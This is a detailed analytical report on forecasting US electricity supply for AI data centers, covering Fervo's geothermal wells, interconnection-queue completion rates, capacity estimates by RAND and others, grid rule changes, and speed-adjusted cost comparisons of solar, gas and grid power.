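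In July 2026 Fervo Energy (2026) announced that its Sawtooth 7 well had taken 21 days to drill, the same as in 2024, but this well was 5.9 km long, including a horizontal section of 2.3 km, and the rock was at 238°C. The company says its drilling rate has risen 143% since the first Cape Station well. Sawtooth 7 averaged about 280 meters a day, so the first well would have averaged about 115.

Longer, wider wells in hotter rock should each produce more power. The same plant would then need fewer wells, which would reduce total drilling time even if each well takes as long to drill. In *Going Hotter*, Latimer (2026), Fervo's chief executive, makes this approach central to the company's strategy.

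The time needed to drill a plant's wells is the number of wells times the days per well, divided by the number of rigs. Fervo now has three rigs. The number of wells is much less certain. In Fervo's 2024 test at Cape Station, one production well delivered up to 107 kg of water a second, enough for over 10 MW. If each production well needs one injection well, 100 MW takes 20 wells. But GeoExpro, a geology magazine critical of Fervo's claims, says the test used two injection wells, which would mean 30 wells per 100 MW. It also estimates the three wells together produced only about 6 MW net, or 2 MW per well, which would mean 50 wells per 100 MW.

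| Wells per 100 MW | Drilling time at 21 days per well | At 30 days per well |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 30 | 6.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 50 | 11.5 months | 16.4 months |

The 30-day column is more realistic for planning, because 21 days is Fervo's record and a rig needs time to move between wells.

Cape Station's second phase is 400 MW, and Fervo had drilled nine of its wells by July 2026. If three rigs each drill a well every 30 days from August, drilling would end in July 2028 for a total of 80 wells, August 2029 for 120, or October 2031 for 200. Fervo's 2028 target therefore depends on averaging about 5 MW per well across injection and production wells. The new wells have a good chance of reaching that, since their horizontal sections are more than twice as long as Project Red's. Some units can open before the last wells are finished, so part of the phase could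 be running in 2028 even if it needs 120 wells.

Fervo has since promised Google another 396 MW from the same field, starting in the third quarter of 2028. At 20 wells per 100 MW, the two projects need about 150 more wells. Three rigs would take until September 2030 to drill them, while six could finish by late August 2028. Oil and gas companies have hundreds of rigs working in the United States, so Fervo can probably hire more, but it would have to hire them soon.

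### What it costs

Fervo put the cost of Cape Station at $7,000 per kilowatt when it went public in May 2026, Canary Media reports. Fervo expects the second phase to cost $5,500 per kilowatt and aims for $3,000 eventually. The $5,500 figure is less than half of TerraPower's 2021 estimate for Kemmerer, and $3,000 would match Noble's recent price for gas plants. Geothermal plants also need no fuel, and last year's federal budget law kept their tax credits.

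Cheaper drilling alone can't get the cost to $3,000 per kilowatt. At $4.8 million per well and 20 wells per 100 MW, drilling costs $960 per kilowatt. At 50 wells, it costs $2,400. Both are less than the $2,500 Fervo still has to save after the second phase, so much of the saving has to come from fracturing, pipes and the power plants. The longer wells probably cost more than $4.8 million each, so there is more to save on drilling, but the starting cost is also higher.

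At $5,500 per kilowatt, the second phase would cost $2.2 billion, as much as Fervo raised in its share sale. The company will need more money for Google's project and for sites elsewhere. Its share price roughly halved by early October, then fell another 30% after a short seller, an investor betting that the price would fall, published a critical report. The shares rose 26% on November 9. Such swings can make it more expensive to raise money.

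### Deals with data center companies

Google and Meta have announced deals for about 800 MW of geothermal power, apart from options and framework agreements.

| Buyer and developer | Size | Announced | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fervo, Nevada | 115 MW, through the utility NV Energy | June 2024 | Not included in the 2028 plans for Cape Station |
| Meta and Sage Geosystems, east of the Rockies | Up to 150 MW | August 2024 | First phase in 2027 |
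| Meta and XGS Energy, New Mexico | 150 MW | June 2025 | 2030 |
| Google and Fervo, Utah | 396 MW | September 2026 | In four steps from the third quarter of 2028 |
| Google's option in Utah | About 600 MW | September 2026 | June 2030 |

The 396 MW contract is the largest so far, and is in addition to the first 500 MW at Cape Station, which Fervo had already sold. But Google may not be able to use all of this power at a data center in 2028. Fervo Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on September 1, describes a plan to supply a possible Google data center in Utah through a private system under a new state law. Fervo expects that system to be ready in the first half of 2030, if regulators approve it. The contract also has terms for counting energy as delivered, which usually apply to power that a plant could have produced but the grid couldn't take. The two companies seem to have planned for the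 wells to be ready before the connection. An AI forecaster should use 2030 for a data center that depends on the private system.

Google and Fervo also have a non-binding 3 GW framework agreement. The option is firmer because Fervo must offer Google the extra capacity or repay some of what Google has paid, though Google can decline the offer.

Meta's deals depend on companies with less experience than Fervo. Sage would build outside the western region where hot rock is closest to the surface, so it would have to drill deeper to reach the same temperature. XGS uses a sealed loop and would need about 136 wells to produce its 150 MW if each well produced as much power as the one in the California test, though XGS surrounds its pipes with a material that should help collect more heat.

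### Falling temperatures, lost water and earthquakes

If water moves through the rock too quickly, it cools the rock faster than heat from deeper rock can rewarm it. The production well then delivers cooler water, and the plant makes less electricity. GeoExpro's *Has enhanced geothermal been proven at scale?* notes that Project Red cooled by 1.4°C in the last 100 days of Fervo's published data, a rate of about 5°C a year. Conventional geothermal projects with pumped wells in Nevada average 0.8°C a year. Over the 15 years of Google's contract, a steady decline would total 75°C at Project Red's rate, or 12°C at the Nevada average. A developer can drill new wells to make up for the decline, but this costs money and occupies rigs that could be used to expand the plant.

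The short seller Morpheus Research claimed that Project Red's water had cooled by 90°F (50°C). This figure seems to come from Nevada's monthly records, which Barnard also examined. The records show a drop of exactly 50°C, from 167°C in May 2026 to 117°C in June, but then a rise to 158°C in July. Rock that had cooled that much would not recover in a month, so the drop more likely came from a change in how the wells were operated or a bad reading. Leveille (2026), in *Morpheus Research's Recent Report on Fervo Energy*, rejects the claim and calls the short seller's report "riddled with errors".

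The temperature drop from 173°C in November 2025 to 167°C in May 2026, while the flow stayed about the same, is less dramatic but more worrying. If water went back underground at about 76°C, as it did in March, the plant would get 6% less heat from each liter, and its electricity output would fall by somewhat more. Fervo says it built Project Red with short, closely spaced wells to learn quickly, and expected it to cool. That's a reasonable explanation, since longer wells set farther apart draw on much more rock. But Cape Station hasn't run long enough to test it, and in 2026 GeoExpro's *Cape Station and the case of the missing reserves report* found no public data from extended testing there.

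Project Red also loses about 30% of the water that Fervo pumps into it. At the flow rate in the 2024 test, a 100 MW plant with that loss would need about 40 million liters of new water a day in a desert. With a 1% loss, it would need less than 1 million. Enverus, an energy research company, says Fervo's permits at Cape Station require losses below 1%, which no commercial project has achieved. Enverus ties that limit to the full 2 GW development, so a smaller plant could probably operate with higher losses. An earlier experiment at Fenton Hill in New Mexico lost 7%. In August 2026, Utah FORGE began a 90- to 120-day test of water loss and cooling in similar rock near Cape Station. Its results should be the best independent evidence so far.

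Pumping water into rock can also cause earthquakes. In 2017 an enhanced geothermal project in Pohang, South Korea, triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that injured dozens of people, and the project never resumed. Fervo followed a federal safety protocol at Project Red and finished the work without incident, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *Fervo Energy announces technology breakthrough* (2023). The danger to people is lower at remote sites like Cape Station than it would be if a developer built next to a city to avoid the transmission problem.

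### How much capacity to expect by 2030 and 2035

Optimists argue that geothermal companies can use the oil industry's existing rigs, crews and methods, and that they improve with every well. Drilling results so far support them. Barnard, who doubted in 2025 that enhanced geothermal could expand easily, writes that Fervo reached commercial scale sooner than he expected. He adds that repeating a whole project in different rock, which Fervo has yet to do, is harder than repeating wells in one field or repeating power units. In a paper on Fervo's drilling, El-Sadi, Gierke and colleagues expect drilling times in a field to fall steeply at first and then level off unless a new technology or well design lowers them again.

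The oil industry can't supply the turbines. JPT's *Geothermal Firm Fervo Energy Debuts on US Stock Market* reports that Fervo has a three-year agreement with the manufacturer Turboden as part of its preparations for 600 MW. Fervo would need equipment for another 500 MW to reach 1.1 GW by 2030. Fervo's turbines are different from gas turbines, so it doesn't have to join the queue at GE Vernova, but it depends on Turboden or another supplier to deliver on time.

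A cautious estimate is that the United States will have 0.5 to 0.9 GW of enhanced geothermal at the end of 2030. The lower figure is Cape Station's first two phases, and the upper one adds Google's 396 MW. Fervo could reach its 1.1 GW target, but only if nearly everything goes to plan. If Google also took up its option, Fervo would have to build more by the end of 2030. Even 1.1 GW is only about 2% of the 50 GW of AI data centers that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for the US in 2030.

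The Department of Energy suggested in 2024 that next-generation geothermal could reach about 90 GW by 2050. To get there from 0.5–0.9 GW in 2030 at a steady rate, capacity would have to grow 26–30% a year, which would bring it to 1.8–2.8 GW in 2035. If it instead doubled every two years from 0.9 GW in 2030, it would reach about 5 GW in 2035. Fervo says it has a pipeline of more than 50 GW, but that figure is an estimate of how much its land might support. It doesn't mean the company has contracts, permits or wells for most of it.

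## Discounting announced capacity for delay and cancellation

Fervo's 50 GW pipeline and the 53 GW of on-site plants that developers have announced but not yet permitted both count as planned US power. Most of that capacity won't be running by 2030. A forecaster can turn a list of planned projects into an expected supply for a given year in five steps:

1. Remove projects that lack a site, a permit or equipment.
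2. Multiply the rest by the share of similar projects that owners finished.
3. Take out the capacity likely to open after the year in question.
4. Convert nameplate capacity to firm capacity.
5. Subtract the firm capacity of plants that will close.

The completion rate in step 2 has to be the rate for the kind of projects still on the list. Projects with signed grid contracts are completed more often than projects in general, so applying the general rate to them would count the same failures twice.

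### Which projects to remove

The interconnection queue is the longest list of announced capacity. The American Public Power Association reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, counted 2,061 GW of generation and storage in US queues at the end of 2025. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, put the total at 1,919 GW in June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) put it at 1,740 GW. All three totals are well above the 1,281 GW of plants that existed at the end of 2025.

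An interconnection agreement, the contract that sets the terms and costs of a plant's connection, is a better sign that a plant will be built than a place in the queue. A place in the queue doesn't show that a developer has land, permits, a buyer or a loan. Berkeley Lab counted 536 GW with a signed or draft agreement, so requiring one removes about three-quarters of the queue on its own.

For gas projects, forecasts should also check for turbine orders. Interconnection.fyi counted 305 GW of gas plants in the interconnection queues in June 2026, 23% more than six months earlier and seven times the capacity of all the gas turbines US buyers ordered in 2025. A large gas plant whose owner has no turbine on order should count as zero for 2030, even if it has an interconnection agreement, unless the owner can buy someone else's turbine delivery slot.

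NextEra had about 13 GW in the queues with a 2026 opening date, but Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* forecast that only 3.3 to 7.1 GW of it would open that year. The lower figure matches the capacity NextEra had under construction.

Berkeley Lab's data leave out on-site power, so it has to be tracked separately. Cleanview counts roughly 90 GW of it, of which about 36 GW had at least a permit by mid-2026.

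### How many projects owners finish

Berkeley Lab also records what happened to older requests. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, give the results at the end of 2024 for projects that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019. (Joseph Rand works at Berkeley Lab and has no connection with the RAND institute.)

| Source | Share of capacity built | Share of projects built | Share of capacity withdrawn |
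|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 30% | 45% | 61% |
| Nuclear | 21% | 58% | 74% |
| Gas | 17% | 30% | 82% |
| Wind | 15% | 20% | 79% |
| Solar | 9% | 13% | 72% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 9% | 51% |
| Geothermal | 6% | 14% | 91% |
| Batteries | 5% | 8% | 63% |
| All | 13% | 19% | 77% |

The newer edition, which adds the requests from 2020 and another year of results, also finds that owners had built 13% of the capacity.

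Large projects fail more often than small ones, so the capacity column is better for forecasting gigawatts. The gap is widest for nuclear. Many of the successful nuclear requests were probably small uprates at existing plants, while developers withdrew most of the big new reactors. The 58% success rate is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of a new Natrium or AP1000. The geothermal rate is also a weak guide to Fervo's plants, because it comes almost entirely from conventional projects.

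These rates probably understate the chance that a serious project gets built. Until recently, a developer could cheaply propose several sites and build on the best one, and each abandoned site counted as a failure. Some solar and battery projects in the table were also still active and may yet open.

A signed agreement improves the odds, though less than one might expect. Owners who signed agreements between 2000 and 2021 had 271 GW running by the end of 2024 and had withdrawn 281 GW. Leaving out projects that were still undecided, the completion rate was:

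271 ÷ (271 + 281) = 49%.

Most of these agreements came from regions with good records, especially the Midwest and Texas, so the rate elsewhere could differ.

### A worked example for 2030

The table below applies the steps to the four main sources in the queues at the end of 2025. It includes only projects with a signed or draft agreement and multiplies their capacity, in gigawatts, by 49%.

| Source | In the queues | With an agreement | Ever finished | Running by end of 2030 | Firm |
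|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 253 | 46 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Solar | 773 | 247 | 121 | 97 | 13 |
| Batteries and other storage | 749 | 165 | 81 | 65 | 32 |
| Wind | 220 | 73 | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Total | 1,995 | 531 | 260 | 208 | 69 |

The fifth column assumes that 80% of the projects that owners finish will be running by the end of 2030, which is a rough guess. Rand and colleagues found a median of 35 months from agreement to commercial operation among plants that opened in 2024. Owners who had an agreement at the end of 2025 have 60 months until the end of 2030, so well over half of the projects they finish should be running by then. The last column uses PJM's firm shares and assumes 50% for storage.

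The remaining step is to subtract retirements. RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) estimates that delaying half of the scheduled retirements of gas and coal plants would keep 22 GW of firm capacity available in 2030. All the scheduled retirements would therefore remove about 44 GW, leaving a net gain of 25 GW from a list of almost 2,000 GW.

Nearly half of the 69 GW is storage, which helps meet peak demand but doesn't generate electricity. Data centers run day and night, so other plants have to produce the electricity that recharges the batteries. Excluding storage, the new plants would add 37 GW of firm capacity, less than the retirements would remove.

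The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because some projects that sign agreements after 2025 will open by 2030. Owners may also keep old plants open longer than planned.

### RAND's estimate of 82 GW

RAND's 2026 study *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* makes a similar calculation for the whole country and also includes on-site power. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reports the results.

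| Where the plants connect | Planned by 2030 (nameplate) | Net firm capacity | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grid | 151 GW | 33 GW | 22% |
| On-site | 149 GW | 49 GW | 33% |
| Total | 300 GW | 82 GW | 27% |

The reductions account for completion rates, retirements, reliability and some other factors. RAND's starting list for the grid is much shorter than the full 2,000 GW queue, so a forecaster shouldn't apply RAND's 22% to the whole queue.

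The grid figure is very sensitive to the completion rate. In its 2025 analysis, RAND found that raising every completion rate by one percentage point would add about 5 GW of firm capacity by 2030. Raising them by five points would add 26 GW and bring the total to 58 GW. That implies a starting figure of 32 GW, almost the same as in the 2026 study. If completion rates were five points lower, the grid would gain only about 7 GW in total.

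In *The arithmetic of availability* (2025), Kenneth Sercy and Liza Reed of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, expect a much higher number, 118 GW by 2030. They multiplied the capacity in the queues by historical completion rates, adjusted for new fast-track programs and for cuts to clean-energy tax credits, and counted only what each source delivers at peak. Of the total, 37 GW comes from gas and nuclear, 26 GW from wind and solar, and 55 GW from storage and hybrid plants.

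Their description of the method doesn't mention retirements. Subtracting 44 GW for these would cut their figure from 118 GW to 74 GW, still more than twice RAND's 33 GW for the grid. The rest of the gap could come from their starting list, which is longer because it includes the whole queue. They also apply completion rates without a separate allowance for delay, so some of their 118 GW may open after 2030. RAND's figure seems safer for planning, though it could easily be 20 GW too low.

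RAND's 49 GW of on-site power is harder to check. Its starting list of 149 GW is much larger than Cleanview's 90 GW, so it probably includes generators at places other than data centers. RAND's figure is 33% of its starting list, and the same share of Cleanview's list is about 30 GW. SemiAnalysis expected 40 GW by 2028.

AI companies won't get all of the 82 GW. Sercy and Reed use a forecast in which users other than data centers, such as homes and factories, add 51 GW to peak demand between 2025 and 2030. Location also limits who can use the new supply. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, according to TechRepublic, and some other regions could lose capacity once old plants close.

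RAND estimates that reforms could add 92 to 297 GW by 2030. The two ends of that range are the sums of four separate estimates:

| Reform | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Faster permits | 16–54 GW |
| Better use of grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Better use of existing power lines | 0–7 GW |
| Backup and on-site generators | 11–106 GW |

Reaching 297 GW would require every reform to achieve its highest estimate within four years. Some of the gains may overlap, because a plant that needs both a permit and a connection could be counted in two rows. Faster approval also wouldn't make gas turbines arrive sooner. The most believable gains by 2030 come from equipment that exists or arrives quickly, such as batteries added at a plant with an existing grid connection, or a data center's backup generators running in an emergency.

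### Time in the queue

Rand and colleagues found that plants that opened in 2024 had waited a median of 55 months after requesting a connection, compared with 36 months for those that opened in 2015 and 22 months for those that opened in 2008. The median for 2025 was 60 months (five years) according to Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026), and 5.5 years according to Interconnection.fyi. It fell to 4.8 years in the first half of 2026.

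Larger plants generally wait longer. Among plants that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median wait was 18 months for those under 5 MW and 56 months for those of 200 MW or more. Wind farms and solar plants with batteries usually take longest. Gas plants and batteries have recently gone through grid studies faster.

These medians cover only plants that opened. A developer who joins the queue today could wait longer than the median, which excludes projects still waiting.

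Texas connects new plants faster than most other regions because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets them connect without first paying for upgrades to distant power lines. If a line gets too full, ERCOT tells some plants to cut their output. Developers in Texas took an average of about 23 months to get from connection request to connection agreement, compared with 35 or 36 months elsewhere. They built 22% of the capacity they had requested between 2000 and 2019, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York.

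Part of the recent improvement comes from Order 2023, a rule from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. Grid operators now study connection requests in groups and give priority to projects that are ready, instead of studying requests one at a time in the order they arrived. Developers have to pay larger deposits and control 90% of the land before they apply, and grid operators can face fines for late studies.

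Developers are giving up on weak projects sooner. Projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had been in the queue for a median of 21 months, down from 40 months in 2024. Some withdrawals are only administrative, though. In May, PJM removed 353 old requests totaling 43 GW because their developers had not reapplied under the new rules.

Projects that enter under these rules should succeed at a higher rate than the 13% in the historical data. It is still unclear how much higher, because hardly any of them have had time to open.

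### New rules for large users

A data center also has to wait for its own grid connection. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider rules for users that draw more than 20 MW, according to FERC. That December FERC ordered PJM to offer new services to data centers built next to power plants, including an interim connection that PJM can interrupt when the grid is short of power. Foley & Lardner expects this to let some data centers start before the utility has finished all the upgrades they need (*FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*).

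FERC went further on June 18, 2026. It ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or change them, and gave them until August 17 to respond, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that the orders don't set one national standard, so each region will have its own rules and start dates. The orders don't cover ERCOT, which is outside FERC's control, or utilities outside the six regions, including those in much of the Southeast and West.

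Texas now studies large users in batches, asks for proof that a project is serious, and offers power "as available" to those who want to connect sooner, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design*. The conditions for connecting can be strict. In July the state regulator approved a second 260 MW Crusoe data center beside the Goodnight wind farm. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that, despite Crusoe's objection, the two data centers must together cut 525.5 MW of demand in an emergency, although the wind farm can produce only 265.5 MW.

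These rules don't add power plants, but they let a data center use capacity that sits idle for most of the year if it uses less when demand peaks. RAND's 82 GW figure assumes that data centers never cut their use at peak times, so the same supply could support more computing if they did. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026) describes more than 40 ways to connect large users faster, and lists interruptible transmission service among those that still need a lot of work. Forecasters should probably count that service in 2026 and 2027 only where a utility has already signed a contract for it.

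### Local opposition and canceled data centers

Residents can stop a data center even when it has power. They object to noise, pollution, water use and higher electricity bills, and opposition comes from both political parties. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of US data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. At EPRI's ratio of about $37 billion per gigawatt, the $162 billion total corresponds to about 4.4 GW. The true capacity could be several times larger if many of the prices cover only the buildings.

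Some local governments have passed moratoria, which are temporary bans on new projects. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents fought a proposed data center. For any project that still needs local approval, a forecaster can assume a delay at least as long as the moratorium. The delay could be longer, since the government may extend the ban or write stricter rules while it lasts.

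The effect of local opposition on power supply depends on where the data center would have got its power. If a town blocks a data center that would have used the grid, the planned power plants can serve other customers. If it blocks a campus with its own generators, that announced capacity is lost along with the demand, though the developer may resell the turbines.

Many data centers will also be late or canceled for other reasons. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that construction had not begun on more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects delays at 50–60% of data center projects (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Discounting the announced power supply but not the announced data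 centers therefore overstates the power shortage.

### Judging a project by similar ones

Completion rates work for long lists of projects, but for a single plant a forecaster can use reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a project's outcome from how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, made this a practical method, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They had found that people who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic because they leave out problems they can't foresee.

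The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, finds how far each overran its original schedule, and applies the typical overrun to the new plan. The spread of overruns also gives a range of completion dates. If eight in ten of those projects finished within twice their planned time, doubling the new project's schedule gives a date it has about an 80% chance of meeting.

*Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 large dams. The dams took 44% longer to build than planned, on average, and eight in ten were late. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) reports average cost overruns of 120% for nuclear plants, 16% for fossil-fuel plants, 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. These figures don't measure delays, but delays and cost overruns often go together because builders have to pay crews and interest until the work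 is finished.

Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so crews soon get good at installing them and one bad panel doesn't hold up the rest. A large reactor or dam is useless until nearly all of it is finished. By that reasoning, a plant made of 500 piston engines belongs closer to solar farms, at least for installation, while a first-of-a-kind reactor belongs with the dams and large reactors.

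The method's main weakness is that people can disagree about which reference class to use. TerraPower can argue that its Kemmerer reactor is much smaller than Vogtle's and simpler than most dams. A skeptic can reply that nobody has built a commercial Natrium reactor before, and that Vogtle 3 took more than three times its planned construction time. Repeating the estimate with two or three plausible classes shows how much it depends on that choice.

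If Kemmerer's 2031 target means the middle of the year, the plant is due to open 62 months after the start of construction. A 44% overrun would extend that to 89 months and move the opening to about September 2033.

### Kemmerer's slip

Another way to estimate delay is to measure how fast a project's target has moved. Kemmerer's moved from 2028 to 2031 between November 2021 and April 2026, so its slip rate was:

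3 years ÷ 4.4 years = 0.68, or about 0.7 years of slip per year.

At that rate, each passing year brings the opening only about 0.3 years closer. In April 2026 the plant was about 5.2 years from a mid-2031 opening, so if that rate continues, it would open in 5.2 ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 16 years, or 2042.

That date is much too pessimistic, because the causes of the early delays, such as the loss of Russian fuel and a late permit application, won't simply repeat. Construction has its own risks, but we can't predict the length of new delays from the earlier ones.

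Vogtle 3 shows that assuming a constant slip rate can be badly misleading. In less than five years after crews poured the first nuclear concrete in March 2013, its target date slipped by 67 months, or more than one year per year. Projecting that rate forward in 2017 would have implied that the reactor would never open. Between then and July 2023, when it entered commercial operation, the target date slipped by only another 20 months, or about 0.3 years per year.

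Vogtle's opening date kept slipping after construction began, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that Kemmerer's will hold. At Vogtle's later rate of 0.3 years of slip per year, Kemmerer would open 5.2 ÷ 0.7 = 7.4 years after April 2026, in about September 2033. The close match with the dam estimate is partly luck, but both suggest that 2033 is a better planning date than 2031.

A supply forecast can replace a single opening date with the probability that a plant will be running by the end of each year. A forecaster who gives Kemmerer a 20% chance of running by the end of 2031 and a 55% chance by the end of 2033 would count 69 MW of its 345 MW for 2031 and 190 MW for 2033. This works best across many unrelated projects, because early and late openings tend to cancel out. The Natrium reactors planned for Meta would use the same design as Kemmerer and may need the same fuel supplier, so one problem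 could delay them all.

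## What a year of waiting costs, and the faster substitutes

If Kemmerer opens in 2033 instead of 2031, a data center that depends on it loses two years of computing. To an AI company, that computing is usually worth much more than the money it could save by waiting for cheap electricity. That is why companies rent turbines, order generators from an aircraft maker and consider power that costs several times the grid price.

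### The value of idle chips

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on the wait. They compare four ways to power a data center:

- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), the kind the grid uses
- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- an ordinary grid connection

Their main case is a site with 100,000 H100 chips and a design load of about 131 MW. They simulate it hour by hour at 4,317 points across the continental United States, and each off-grid design must meet the full load in at least 99% of hours. They allow 24 months for solar, 48 for gas, and 30 to 60 for a grid connection, depending on the region.

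They value lost time at the rental price of an H100, $2.40 an hour. A company that can't earn that much from its own use of a chip would do better to rent it out. If all the chips sit idle for a year, the company forgoes:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion.

The site draws about 100 MW on average, including cooling, or 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. At 6 cents per kWh, slightly more than industrial customers pay in East Texas, that electricity costs $53 million, and a year of lost computing is worth 40 times as much.

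To compare designs, Newkirk and colleagues add the lost computing to the levelized cost of energy, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it delivers:

speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(C + O + V) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [E ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

For each year t, C is the cost of building the plant, O is the cost of running it, V is the value of lost computing and E is the electricity that reaches the data center. V is that year's idle hours times the number of chips times the rental price. The discount rate r is 7%, so money and electricity count for less the later they come. The 0.5 is there because each year's amounts are counted as arriving mid-year. Both sums cover the same period of about 27 years for every design, so a design that takes longer to build has a larger V and fewer years of E.

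The table shows what the wait alone adds to the cost of each kilowatt-hour for the 100,000-chip site.

| Years until power | Discounted value of lost computing | Added cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.9 billion | $0.43 |
| 3 | $5.7 billion | $0.67 |
| 4 | $7.4 billion | $0.95 |
| 5 | $8.9 billion | $1.25 |

In West Texas, electricity from the DC solar design costs $0.27 per kWh, which gives it a speed-adjusted cost of about $0.70. If grid power there costs $0.06 and takes three years to arrive, its speed-adjusted cost is about the same, at $0.73, even though the solar electricity costs more than four times as much before the adjustment. A gas plant that takes four years would have a higher speed-adjusted cost than either, even if its electricity were free.

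### Which design wins where

On electricity cost alone, the grid is usually cheapest. When Newkirk and colleagues include the cost of waiting, DC solar with batteries is cheapest in 85% of locations. The grid is cheapest in the other 15%, including Maine, East Texas and Georgia, where connections are relatively quick. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar is still cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. Gas then does best in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest.

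These are shares of the mapped area, much of which is sunny land where nobody plans to build a data center, so they don't show that solar is the best choice for 85% of planned AI capacity.

Direct current (DC) helps because solar panels and batteries produce it and chips run on it. An AC system has to convert the power to AC and back. About 90% of the panels' output reaches the chips in the DC design, compared with 83% in the AC design, and the owner doesn't need inverters. This lowers the cost of electricity by an average of 18%, or about 9 cents per kWh. However, some DC safety equipment isn't on the market yet, and nobody has tested a complete system above 100 MW. An owner who prefers standard AC equipment would pay $0.33 per kWh in West Texas, which is enough to make the grid the slightly better choice there.

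Long cloudy spells affect the cost of solar power with batteries more than average sunshine does. Newkirk and colleagues compare a site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year. Electricity costs $0.21 per kWh in Colorado and $0.61 in California, because the California site needs far more panels and batteries to get through its worst five days.

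### Testing the assumptions

**The 24-month solar build.** Experts told Newkirk and colleagues that solar projects with batteries take 16 to 24 months. Gorgian's brief for EPRI lists three to six years for solar projects, but that includes the grid connection, which an off-grid site avoids. If the West Texas project took three years, its speed-adjusted cost would rise from $0.70 to $0.94, and the grid would be clearly cheaper on that measure. Solar would still be cheaper in a sunny region with a five-year wait for the grid. Export restrictions are another risk. Battery parts now take about 12 months to arrive, but if restrictions cut off the existing makers, building a new supply chain could take 18 to 36 months.

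The $2.40 hourly rental price is now too low for H100s. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%. By mid-October, renters were paying an average of $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, a lost year costs $2.4 billion.

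The comparison depends on chip rents two to five years from now, when the solar site would be running and the others would still be waiting. Newkirk and colleagues assume that rents stay constant and calculate that solar beats the grid in half of all locations if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61. If rents fell 20% a year, a chip that earns $2.40 today would earn $1.54 in two years, just below that level. The market may expect some decline, because TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that short-term rents for the newer B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026, while two-year contracts rose only 14%. But a company that gets power in 2028 can install that year's chips, which will probably earn more per megawatt than an H100 does now.

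The formula counts chips as idle from the start of the project, although no sensible company would buy them that long before the power is ready. Newkirk and colleagues point out that this hardly affects the ranking of the designs, because every design includes the same first two years of waiting.

A bigger problem is that they count the full rent as a loss. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet loses the rent but also postpones paying for the chips. At EPRI's ratio of about $37 billion per gigawatt, a 131 MW site costs $4.9 billion. Spread over five years, that is $1.11 per chip-hour, so the net loss at a rent of $2.40 is $1.29. The grid would then beat solar in more than half of locations. At October's rent of $2.74, the net loss is $1.63, and the grid and solar are about even. So the 85% result applies best to a company that already owns chips or has committed to buying them.

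However, some AI companies earn much more from a chip than its rent. The rent is $16 billion a year per gigawatt of design load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a $5 billion plant pays for itself in 20 days, which implies about $90 billion a year per gigawatt.

A site with 99% uptime can be short of full power for 88 hours a year. Going from 90% to 99% is worth about $0.20 per kWh in computing, but going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about a tenth of that, and Newkirk and colleagues find no location where it pays for itself. Uptime of 99% suits training, which can pause and restart, better than a service that millions of people use at all hours. Newkirk and colleagues size each plant for a typical year's weather. Sizing it for actual years from 2010 to 2023 raises the cost by a median of 4.5%.

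**Land.** An example design for a 65 MW data center in southern California has 447 MW of solar panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. At that ratio, a 1 GW data center needs 6.8 GW of panels on about 45 square miles (115 km²). Microsoft's 2.7 GW Fairwater campus would need about 120 square miles with California's sunshine, and more in Wisconsin, where it is located. The price of land barely affects the result, but Newkirk and colleagues assume that the developer can get the land without delay. That's plausible for 131 MW in a desert but much less so for several gigawatts near a city.

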